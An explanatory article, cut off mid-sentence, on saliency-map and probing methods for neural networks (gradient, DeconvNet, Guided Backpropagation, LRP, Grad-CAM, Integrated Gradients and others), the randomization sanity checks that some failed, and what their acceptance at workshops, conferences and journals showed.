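# Published saliency and probing methods that failed sanity checks, and what their acceptance at venues showed

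## What saliency maps and probes are meant to show

Researchers use saliency maps and probes to study how a trained neural network arrives at its output. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is a picture the size of the input that marks how much each part of the input supposedly matters to the output. If a network labels a photograph "junco", the map should mark the pixels that led it to that label. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers inside a larger network. Conferences and journals published many saliency methods and probing studies between 2013 and 2018. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) counts saliency maps among the most popular ways to explain a single prediction in computer vision.

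Some saliency methods produce nearly the same map whether or not the network has learned anything. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers and found that the maps from one well-known method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. Another group had meanwhile built that method into a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound images. So a method can pass review and come into general use before anyone notices this defect. We need to know what the methods compute, and what it would mean for them to be right, before we can say what acceptance at a venue showed about such a method.

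### Networks, logits and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and puts out one number for each class it can recognize. Between the two lie layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common choice for that function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: max(0, x), which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations, and they serve as the input of the next layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as one nested formula:

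f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Here Wⁱ and bⁱ are the weights and biases of layer i, and φ is the ReLU or a similar function. Without φ, the formula would reduce to a single linear one, which would need little explanation.

A network's weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on labelled examples. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) set out to explain a classifier trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image. Replacing the trained weights of such a network with random numbers keeps its architecture but erases everything it learned from the images.

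The last layer gives each class c a score S_c, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(S_c) by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

The gradient of a network's output describes how fast that output changes when each input changes a little. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backward through the layers, starting at the output. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while a saliency map uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed.

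### From a linear model to a saliency map

Even for a linear model with two inputs, "Which input mattered more?" has more than one sensible reading. The model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂), which Adebayo and colleagues use as their elementary example of an explanation. If w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, raising x₁ by one raises the output by 3, and raising x₂ by one raises it by 0.5, so the first input matters six times as much. But for the input (1, 10), the output is 8, of which the first input contributes 3 and the second 5, so the second matters more. Both answers are correct. The gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change, while the products of weight and input show how much each input contributed to this output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect such products when they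 debug linear models.

A deep network has no single set of coefficients to read off, so Simonyan and colleagues approximated it with a linear model near a given image I₀. There, the class score S_c(I) is roughly wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. Their map shows the gradient's absolute value at each pixel, using the largest value among the colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass.

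The approximation can mislead further away from the image. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which would suggest that x is irrelevant, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Partly because of such cases, and partly because plain gradient maps look noisy, researchers devised many other attribution methods, which are procedures that produce a saliency map for a given network and input.

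### Probes

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a probe g that maps f_l(x), the activations of an original model f at layer l, to some property z. For example, f might classify the sentiment of a text while g predicts the part of speech of its words. Researchers train only g and leave f unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version and observed that a linear classifier could separate the classes better at deeper layers.

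Researchers usually take high probe accuracy as evidence that a layer contains information about the property, and low accuracy as evidence that the information is absent or unusable. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which is impossible to judge without a comparison. The score also depends partly on what the probe itself learns, a point that later became the basis for a separate critique using randomly assigned labels. And because researchers train the probe separately from the network, a successful probe shows only that the property can be predicted from the activations, not whether the network uses it.

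### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which papers on explanation had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

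An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

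A faithful map can also look wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for it would mark the snow, and a viewer who expected it to mark the animal's face would probably call it a bad map. Drawing on earlier work, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that a viewer cannot tell just by looking at an odd map whether the network or the explanation method is at fault.

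Classifiers can be checked against labels, but saliency maps usually have no ground truth to check against. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to give the right explanation would not need one. A box that someone draws around a bird shows where the bird is, but not what the network used. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) treats these as two different notions of a correct explanation.

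Wang and colleagues note that a prediction does not determine a unique set of importance scores. An input with d features needs d scores, but the prediction is a single number, so infinitely many sets of scores fit it. One way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see whether the class score drops. But Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop only because the damaged image resembles nothing in the training data.

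Disagreements between methods are hard to resolve. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four popular methods to one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence in favour. Rawal and colleagues even dispute treating a linear model's coefficients as its correct explanation, arguing that the coefficients are the same for every input and so cannot distinguish one prediction from another.

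Saliency maps can be checked against a known answer only in constructed settings. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) describes one in which certain regions of the image cannot influence the output, so any importance a map assigns to them must be an error. Nobody knows which regions have no influence when an ordinary classifier is given an ordinary photograph.

### The logic of a randomization check

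A randomization check tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned, not whether the map is correct, so it doesn't require a known correct map. Adebayo and colleagues borrowed the idea from randomization tests in statistics. Their parameter randomization test compares a map from the trained network with a map of the same image made after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. If the two maps are nearly alike, the first depended little on the learned weights. The gradient passes this test for the linear model, because replacing the weights 3 and 0.5 with random values changes the gradient to those values.

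Adebayo and colleagues' data randomization test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that the network can only memorize them. In their example, the images are CT scans and the labels are randomly assigned diagnoses. A method that produces the same maps for both networks cannot have explained anything about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

An edge detector illustrates what the checks are meant to catch. It marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a neural network, so scrambling a classifier's weights would not change its output. Adebayo and colleagues found that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps, with the marks often falling on the object that the classifier named. A viewer who judges by eye could easily accept such a picture as an explanation.

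The same reasoning applies to probes, which can be tested on a network with random weights for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a small demonstration with the language model BERT. After all of BERT's weights were randomized, a simple probe still predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy, using 300 film-review sentences as input. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found apparently significant brain activity. A probing score well above chance can therefore be hardly better than the score from an untrained network.

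Failing the check is evidence against a method, but a method can pass and still be wrong, so passing is only weak evidence in its favor. For example, a method could explain the linear model above by reporting its two weights in the wrong order, (w₂, w₁). It would pass because its output changes whenever the weights change, yet it would be wrong about both inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artifacts "a low bar".

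Failing a sanity check rules a method out only for tasks that depend on what the network learned, such as finding out why a classifier makes a certain error. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map which ignores the weights might still carry some information about the architecture, and they did not want their paper read as "a verdict on existing methods". Jacovi and Goldberg have a more general worry about tests that can only disprove an explanation. Every explanation simplifies, they argue, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the model. They would rather measure faithfulness by degrees. Their worry is fair, but a map that stays the same after everything the network learned has been removed has a larger problem than a loss of detail on some inputs.

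### Venues and what reviewers judge

Work on these methods appeared at conferences and workshops, in journals, and as preprints and web articles. The main track of a large conference, such as ICML or NeurIPS, carries the most prestige in machine learning, where conferences have much of the standing that journals have in other sciences. A few reviewers read each submission on a fixed schedule, and accepted papers are published in the proceedings. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually with lighter review, and they often accept unfinished work. Journals allow more rounds of review. Belinkov's article, for example, was submitted in March 2021, resubmitted with revisions in July and accepted in September. Preprints are manuscripts that authors post on a public server without peer review, and most web articles get no outside review either.

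The same work may appear in more than one of these. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* circulated as a preprint from December 2025 and later appeared on the ICML 2026 website. Other researchers can read, use and cite a method long before any reviewer approves it, so wide use doesn't by itself mean that a method has been accepted.

Conference reviewers typically judge a paper's originality, technical soundness, clarity and significance from the manuscript, and seldom rerun the experiments. The faithfulness of an explanation method would fall under soundness, which reviewers judge largely from the evidence the authors chose to include. Nauta and colleagues collected 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable and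 that the authors may have picked by hand. One in five included a user study, which can test whether people find an explanation convincing or helpful but, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, not whether it is faithful. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) finds that applied papers on detecting AI-made images still typically print a few maps as illustration, which leaves readers unable to tell an informative map from an uninformative one.

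## 2013 to 2018: the saliency methods and the evidence behind their acceptance

Between 2013 and 2018, eleven papers introduced most of the saliency methods that researchers later tested with randomization checks. Most of these methods propagate values backward from a class score through the network's layers to the pixels. They differ in the rule they apply at each layer, and a small change in that rule can determine whether a map shows evidence against a class as well as evidence for it. Methods whose rule departs from the gradient are called modified backpropagation methods.

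### Three ways back through a ReLU

In the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, the gradient of the class score passes back through a ReLU unchanged if the unit's input was positive. Otherwise it becomes zero, because a small change in the input does not change the unit's output.

DeconvNet, short for deconvolutional network, came out a month before the gradient map and had a different purpose. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had excited a chosen neuron inside the network. Their procedure sets all other activations in that neuron's layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse, in three steps:

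- It undoes max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small region, by putting each value back where the maximum had stood. Zeiler and Fergus call these recorded positions switches.
- It applies a ReLU to the signal on its way down, which removes negative values.
- It applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Zeiler and Fergus justified the second step by noting that the network's activations are never negative, so their reconstruction should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that the other two steps are the same as in gradient backpropagation. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation uses the sign of the unit's input and DeconvNet uses the sign of the signal being passed back.

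Guided Backpropagation applies both tests. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, let a signal through only if the unit's input and the signal from above are both positive. They wanted to keep out neurons that lower the activation under study. Take a single ReLU unit whose input is either 2 or −1, and let the signal arriving from above be either 3 or −3. The three rules then pass on the following values:

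| Input to the unit | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient passes the −3, which means raising this unit's output would lower the class score. DeconvNet is the only method that passes a signal through a unit that was inactive for this image. Guided Backpropagation passes the least, which helps explain why its maps look clean, but it also drops information about the class. Suppose two units both have an input of 2, and the class score is three times the first unit's output minus three times the second's, so the score is zero. The gradient gives 3 and −3, while Guided Backpropagation gives 3 and 0, as if the image contained only evidence for the class. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither DeconvNet nor their own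 method computes a true gradient.

### Dividing up the score

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) put these methods into one class with a newer one, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), on the ground that they differ mainly in how they cross ReLU and convolutional layers. Unlike the gradient, though, LRP divides the score itself among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output neuron a relevance equal to the score and require the relevances in every layer to add up to that same total. In their basic rule, often called the z-rule, neuron j hands its relevance R_j down to each input i in proportion to what that input contributed:

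R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j, where z_ij = x_i w_ij and z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

For the linear model with weights 3 and 0.5 and the input (1, 10), the rule returns the contributions 3 and 5. (The total is exact only without a bias, which otherwise absorbs some relevance.)

The z-rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 6, 2 and −7.9, they sum to 0.1, and one unit of relevance turns into 60, 20 and −79. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which loses some relevance on the way. The other, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

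R_{i←j} = R_j (α z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻), with α + β = 1

Here z_ij⁺ and z_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their sums. Consider a neuron without a bias that receives 6, 2 and −6, so its activation is 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2. The z-rule assigns the inputs relevances of 6, 2 and −6. With α = 2 and β = −1, a setting that Bach and colleagues used for photographs, the inputs get 3, 1 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 1.5, 0.5 and 0. All three results add up to 2, but the last setting gives no relevance to the input that lowered the neuron's activation.

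Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived that last setting in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, objecting that the choice among propagation rules had been mostly heuristic. They treat each neuron as a small function of its inputs, look for a nearby point where that function is zero (a root point), and credit each input with its share of the difference. For neurons whose inputs cannot be negative, they look for the root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. In the example, shrinking the 6 and the 2 by a quarter brings the sum to zero. This removes 1.5 and 0.5, the same amounts the αβ-rule gives with α = 1 and β = 0. They call the resulting rule the z⁺-rule. Pixels can be negative after preprocessing, so the lowest layer uses a variant that accounts for the smallest and largest allowed pixel values.

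Excitation Backprop uses nearly the same arithmetic but derives it from a model of human visual attention. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes a walker that starts at the output neuron and moves down one layer at a time. At each neuron, the walker chooses among the inputs with positive weights, with probability proportional to activation times weight. The map shows the probability that the walker passes through each location. At the example neuron, the walker goes to the first input with probability 6/8, to the second with probability 2/8 and never to the third. If the neuron's own share is 2, the first two inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5, as before. Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

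In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, their map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, so they added a contrastive version. It creates an artificial "non-elephant" output by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights, subtracts the map for that output from the map for "elephant", and keeps only the positive values.

### Feature maps, baselines and averages

Grad-CAM doesn't go all the way back to the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map Aᵏ a weight α_k, the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. The saliency map is then

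L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

If two feature maps have weights 2 and −1, a position with activations 3 and 1 scores 5. A position with activations 1 and 4 scores −2, which the ReLU changes to 0. The software enlarges the resulting blurry patch to cover the image. To regain fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply it pixel by pixel by a Guided Backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

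Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the image with a baseline, such as a black picture. In the version by Sundararajan and colleagues, the importance of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. This fixes the case where the plain gradient failed, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Starting from 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose.

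*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass. Its Rescale rule replaces each ReLU's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. If a unit's input goes from −1 to 3, its output goes from 0 to 3, so the factor is 3/4, where the gradient would have been 1. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative changes separately, so influences that cancel each other do not disappear from the map.

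SmoothGrad is an averaging step that works with any of these maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image many times, compute a map M for each noisy copy, and take the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k), with ε_k drawn from a normal distribution

PatternNet and PatternAttribution change the numbers that the backward pass uses. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, argue that weights are a poor guide to what a neuron detects, because even a linear model uses some of them to cancel noise. For a neuron with inputs x and output y = wᵀx, they estimate from training data a pattern

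a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

which describes how the inputs tend to move together with the output. PatternNet sends the signal back through a in place of w, and PatternAttribution uses the product of w and a, entry by entry. For ReLU networks, Kindermans and colleagues estimate the patterns with separate statistics for the cases in which a neuron is active.

### Where the papers appeared

Three of the eleven papers appeared at workshops, six in main conference tracks and two in journals. ICLR and ICML are general machine learning conferences, while ECCV and ICCV specialize in computer vision.

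| Method | Paper | Venue and track | Evidence besides example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Simonyan and colleagues | ICLR 2014, workshop | Object localization |
| DeconvNet | Zeiler and Fergus | ECCV 2014, main track | Covering parts of images; a better network design |
| Guided Backpropagation | Springenberg and colleagues | ICLR 2015, workshop | None |
| LRP | Bach and colleagues | *PLoS ONE*, 2015, journal | Pixel flipping |
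| Deep Taylor Decomposition | Montavon and colleagues | *Pattern Recognition*, 2017, journal | Formal properties, proved and measured |
| Excitation Backprop | Zhang and colleagues | ECCV 2016, main track | Object and phrase localization |
| Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Selvaraju and colleagues | ICCV 2017, main track | Localization, user studies, agreement with occlusion |
| Integrated Gradients | Sundararajan and colleagues | ICML 2017, main track | Axioms |
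| DeepLIFT | Shrikumar and colleagues | ICML 2017, main track | Pixel removal, simulated DNA |
| SmoothGrad | Smilkov and colleagues | ICML 2017, workshop | None |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Kindermans and colleagues | ICLR 2018, main track | A measure of signal quality, patch removal |

Guided Backpropagation has the weakest claim to peer-reviewed acceptance. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists the method's source as an ICLR 2015 workshop paper, in which Springenberg and colleagues mainly asked whether image classifiers need pooling layers. They built networks from convolutions alone and reached an error of 9.08 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The best earlier result under the same conditions was 9.69 percent. All the tables in the workshop paper describe network designs or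 report classification errors.

Springenberg and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in the last part of their experiments to get a "first impression" of what their ImageNet network had learned. They needed a new method because DeconvNet relies on the switches from max pooling, which their network did not use. A reviewer could have recommended the paper for its classification results and barely considered the visualizations, so the workshop's decision is weak evidence of what reviewers thought of Guided Backpropagation. The method reached a main track two years later as one of the two factors in Guided Grad-CAM, but those reviewers were judging a claim about the combination.

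Bach and colleagues used the extra space in the journal version of LRP to cover several classifiers and several rules. This breadth makes it harder to tell which rule the evidence supports, as the pixel-flipping experiments show.

### Pictures

All eleven papers print example maps, and for Guided Backpropagation these are the only evidence. Springenberg and colleagues compared three methods on the same images and preferred theirs because its pictures were sharper and more recognizable. DeconvNet did badly on their network even after they inserted pooling layers, and they suspected this was because they had added the layers only after training. They therefore repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start, and Guided Backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. This addressed the concern that DeconvNet had been at a disadvantage, but it did not establish whether the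 cleaner pictures accurately showed what the network was using.

Springenberg and colleagues also observed that DeconvNet's reconstructions do not show learned features directly, because its switches come from a forward pass on a particular image. When they tried to reconstruct features without an image, they got clear patterns for the lower layers but no recognizable structure for the higher ones. Guided Backpropagation solved this by using the pattern of active ReLUs in place of the switches. Some of the structure in its pictures could therefore come from the image rather than from what the network learned, and viewers cannot tell the two apart by eye.

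Smilkov and colleagues defended judging saliency maps by eye, arguing that no ground truth existed for them. They checked whether the maps highlighted the object and whether maps for two objects in the same image differed. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) described the typical reliance on visual inspection by a method's own authors as a major limitation of the whole approach. Sharpness still counted as a merit in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), which credits Guided Backpropagation with slightly sharper maps than the gradient.

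### Finding the object

Localization tests check a saliency map against a hand-drawn outline of the object, rather than relying on the author's visual judgment. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, which allowed five guesses per image. They took the strongest 5 percent of pixels in a map as samples of the object's colours and the weakest 30 percent as samples of the background. The GraphCut segmentation algorithm then used those colours to draw the object's boundary. Their error was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which had trained for the localization task. This was a good result for a network trained only on class labels, and it beat the 50.0 percent that the same group's fully supervised system had scored a year earlier. But the map only had to put its strongest pixels somewhere on the object, because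 GraphCut found the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues designed a test with less processing, called the Pointing Game. A method scores a hit if the strongest point of its map lies on, or within 15 pixels of, an object of the named class. A baseline that always points at the centre of the image scored 69.5 percent on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. On CNN-S, one of the three networks, LRP scored 68.1 percent, slightly below that baseline. The gradient scored 78.6 percent on the same network, and the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop scored 78.7 percent.

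The methods' scores differ more on a harder subset, in which the object is small and the image contains at least one other kind of object. The centre baseline scored 42.6 percent. With the network GoogleNet, contrastive Excitation Backprop scored 72.3 percent and class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, scored 61.9 percent. This is evidence that the contrastive maps distinguish between objects in the same image. The ranking changed in a second test, in which Zhang and colleagues drew boxes around the main object of an image. The contrastive version failed on 57.0 percent of images, against 38.7 percent for the plain version and 41.6 percent for the gradient. They explain that contrastive maps mark only the most distinctive part of an object, while a box has to cover all of it.

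More seriously, a localization test can count a faithful map as wrong. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph in which the map for "sink" falls on the faucet. They count this as a failure and attribute it to faucets and sinks often appearing together in the training images. But the map may have been right about the network, which could have been using faucets to identify sinks, as the earlier classifier used snow to identify wolves. Bach and colleagues had refused to use object outlines for this reason. In their maps of handwritten digits, the empty space at the top of a 4 counts as strong evidence for a 4, because a stroke there would make it a 9. A test based on the digit's outline would count that evidence as an error.

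### Covering and removing pixels

A test that changes the image and measures the network's response comes closer to testing faithfulness. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three photographs and recorded the network's response at each position. When the square covered the region that DeconvNet had shown for a feature map, that map's activity dropped sharply. They took this as validation of their other pictures too, though three images are weak evidence for that. The experiment also showed that a picture of one feature may not explain the network's output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature responded to lettering, but the classifier's answer depended mostly on the wheel.

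Zeiler and Fergus also used DeconvNet to improve a well-known earlier network. The pictures revealed artifacts in the network's second layer, which they traced to large steps between filter positions. Using smaller filters and smaller steps removed the artifacts and cut the top-5 error on the validation images from 18.2 to 16.5 percent. The pictures must therefore have captured something about the old network, though this success concerned the low layers and not the explanation of a class score.

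Bach and colleagues introduced the pixel-flipping test. They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with white coded as −1 and black as 1, and flipped pixels by reversing the sign. When they flipped the most relevant pixels first, the score for the correct digit fell quickly and another digit soon overtook it. When they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero, the score fell much more slowly. For comparison, they also plotted the effect of flipping pixels at random. Flipping the highest-scoring empty pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, which shows what the network was relying on.

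This flipping test was the best early evidence for any of the methods, but Bach and colleagues ran it with only one LRP rule, the z-rule, on fully connected networks that classified digits. For the large convolutional network that classified photographs, they used the ε- and αβ-rules and showed only pictures, so the flipping results did not test either rule on photographs. They also warned that digits gave their method a mild advantage.

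Later papers adopted similar tests. Shrikumar and colleagues erased the pixels that DeepLIFT marked as favouring one digit over another and measured how far the network's preference shifted. They also trained a network on artificial DNA sequences containing motifs they had planted, so they knew where the relevant letters were. Kindermans and colleagues blanked out patches of ImageNet photographs in order of importance. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches one at a time and reported that Grad-CAM maps agreed better with the resulting drops in score than Guided Backpropagation maps did.

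### Axioms and user studies

Some authors argued from properties that any good explanation should have. Montavon and colleagues call a map consistent if its values add up to the network's output and none is negative. They proved that their rules guarantee this for a network with one hidden layer whose biases are never positive. They then tested the rules on a network that detected a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and the sums matched the theory. The values in gradient-based maps did not add up to the output, and these maps put much of their relevance on the empty border.

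Consistency is a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues point out that a map that spreads the output evenly over all pixels meets it, and so does a map that assigns the whole output to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues had made a similar point about the conservation of relevance. The network's weights affect only the overall brightness of these two maps, so a proof of consistency could not by itself show that a map reflected anything the network had learned about which pixels matter.

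Sundararajan and colleagues proposed three stricter axioms. Completeness requires importance scores to add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and for the baseline. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for an input if the image and the baseline differ only in that input and produce different outputs. Implementation invariance requires the same map for any two networks that give the same output for every input. They showed that DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation break sensitivity, and that DeepLIFT and LRP break implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients satisfies all three axioms. The axioms thus tie a map to the function that the network computes, which an even spread of relevance does not do, but they leave the choice of baseline to the user.

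Only Selvaraju and colleagues made user studies a main part of their case. They showed people maps for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object the map depicted. People answered correctly 61 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 percent with Guided Backpropagation, so they often could not tell which class a Guided Backpropagation map was supposed to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues presented this as a reason to prefer their own method, but it was also an early sign of a problem with Guided Backpropagation.

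### Trained networks only

None of the eleven papers compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one. Their tests used only trained networks and checked whether the map looked right, found the object, predicted the effect of removing pixels or had certain formal properties. The comparison would have taken little compute, since a network with random weights needs no training and most of these methods need only one backward pass per image.

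Zeiler and Fergus came close to testing how much their DeconvNet pictures depended on the learned weights. They printed pictures of the same features after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 passes through the training images. The lower layers settled within a few passes and the upper ones only after 40 to 50, and they concluded from this that networks need long training. But even the earliest pictures came from a network that had already learned from 1.3 million images. Each picture also uses whichever training image excited the feature most at that point, so the photograph often changes along with the weights, and the series can't separate their effects.

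Bach and colleagues compared a network trained for 10,000 steps with one trained for a million and found that relevance spread over wider areas in the less trained network. Both could already classify digits, with accuracies of about 97.0 and 99.2 percent. Bach and colleagues expected a poor classifier to give less informative maps and offered as examples two photographs of toilet paper, which the network had barely recognized. Selvaraju and colleagues asked people to judge from the maps which of two networks was more reliable, but both networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, were fully trained. Zhang and colleagues' image-centre baseline was a control that showed how high a method could score in the Pointing Game without using the network.

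Bach and colleagues asked whether their maps merely traced edges. They compared LRP maps of two lamps and a rooster with edge images of the same photographs, and noted that LRP assigned little relevance to the boldly patterned wallpaper behind one of the lamps. From this they concluded that LRP is not an edge detector.

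## 2016 to 2018: early objections and the two randomization tests

Bach and colleagues had judged by eye that LRP does not merely trace edges. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tested more directly what determines a saliency map by keeping the photograph fixed and changing something else, such as the neuron under study, the encoding of the pixels or the network's weights. Many of the critics had designed saliency methods themselves. Vedaldi had helped invent the plain gradient map, and Kindermans was first author of the PatternNet paper. Been Kim had worked on SmoothGrad before she co-wrote both a critique using shifted inputs and the paper by Adebayo and colleagues that introduced the randomization tests.

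### One map for many neurons

DeconvNet produces a picture by running a backward pass from the neuron under study, using pooling switches recorded during the forward pass on the photograph. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation also use recorded masks of which ReLU units were active. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the influence of the neuron from that of these records in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house, kept the records, and started the backward pass in three ways: from the most active neuron, from another neuron picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer.

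The three pictures barely differed for DeconvNet, the plain gradient, or DeSaliNet, a hybrid that treats ReLUs exactly as Guided Backpropagation does. They differed least when the pass started from the last layer, where each neuron represents a class. The gradient and DeSaliNet did highlight the object in the foreground, but it was the same object whichever class neuron Mahendran and Vedaldi selected.

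Mahendran and Vedaldi also traced the crisp outlines to an extra ReLU applied to the signal during the backward pass. Of the eight variants of the backward pass they built, only the four with this ReLU recovered the edges of the image. Outlines remained recognizable even in a variant that ignored the pooling switches and put every value back in the centre of its region. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). The edges stay visible when the strengths are replaced with random numbers, as long as the positions are kept. Pooling switches and ReLU masks similarly record where units responded but not how strongly, so a backward pass that starts from random numbers can still produce a recognizable image of the object.

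The same maps did well at finding objects. On 4,276 photographs, Mahendran and Vedaldi gave each map to GrabCut, a program that cuts an object out of its background. With AlexNet, GrabCut labeled 82.8 percent of pixels correctly using the gradient, 82.3 percent using DeSaliNet, and 75.9 percent using DeconvNet. Using a fixed blurry blob in place of a map, it scored 79.0 percent. The gradient and DeSaliNet beat the blob even though their maps hardly depended on the class. This weakens the localization evidence in several of the earlier papers, since a map can find the object without explaining the class score.

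Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the similarity of the maps by eye, without measuring it. They came close to a random-weights test in one figure, which used random filters in the backward pass but no information recorded from the photograph. That figure was meant to show that the extent of the visible area depends on the architecture. They did not compare complete maps from a trained and an untrained network.

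### Signal and distractor

In the PatternNet paper, Kindermans and colleagues argued that an explanation method should at least work for a linear model, and that DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and LRP do not. Their example has two inputs:

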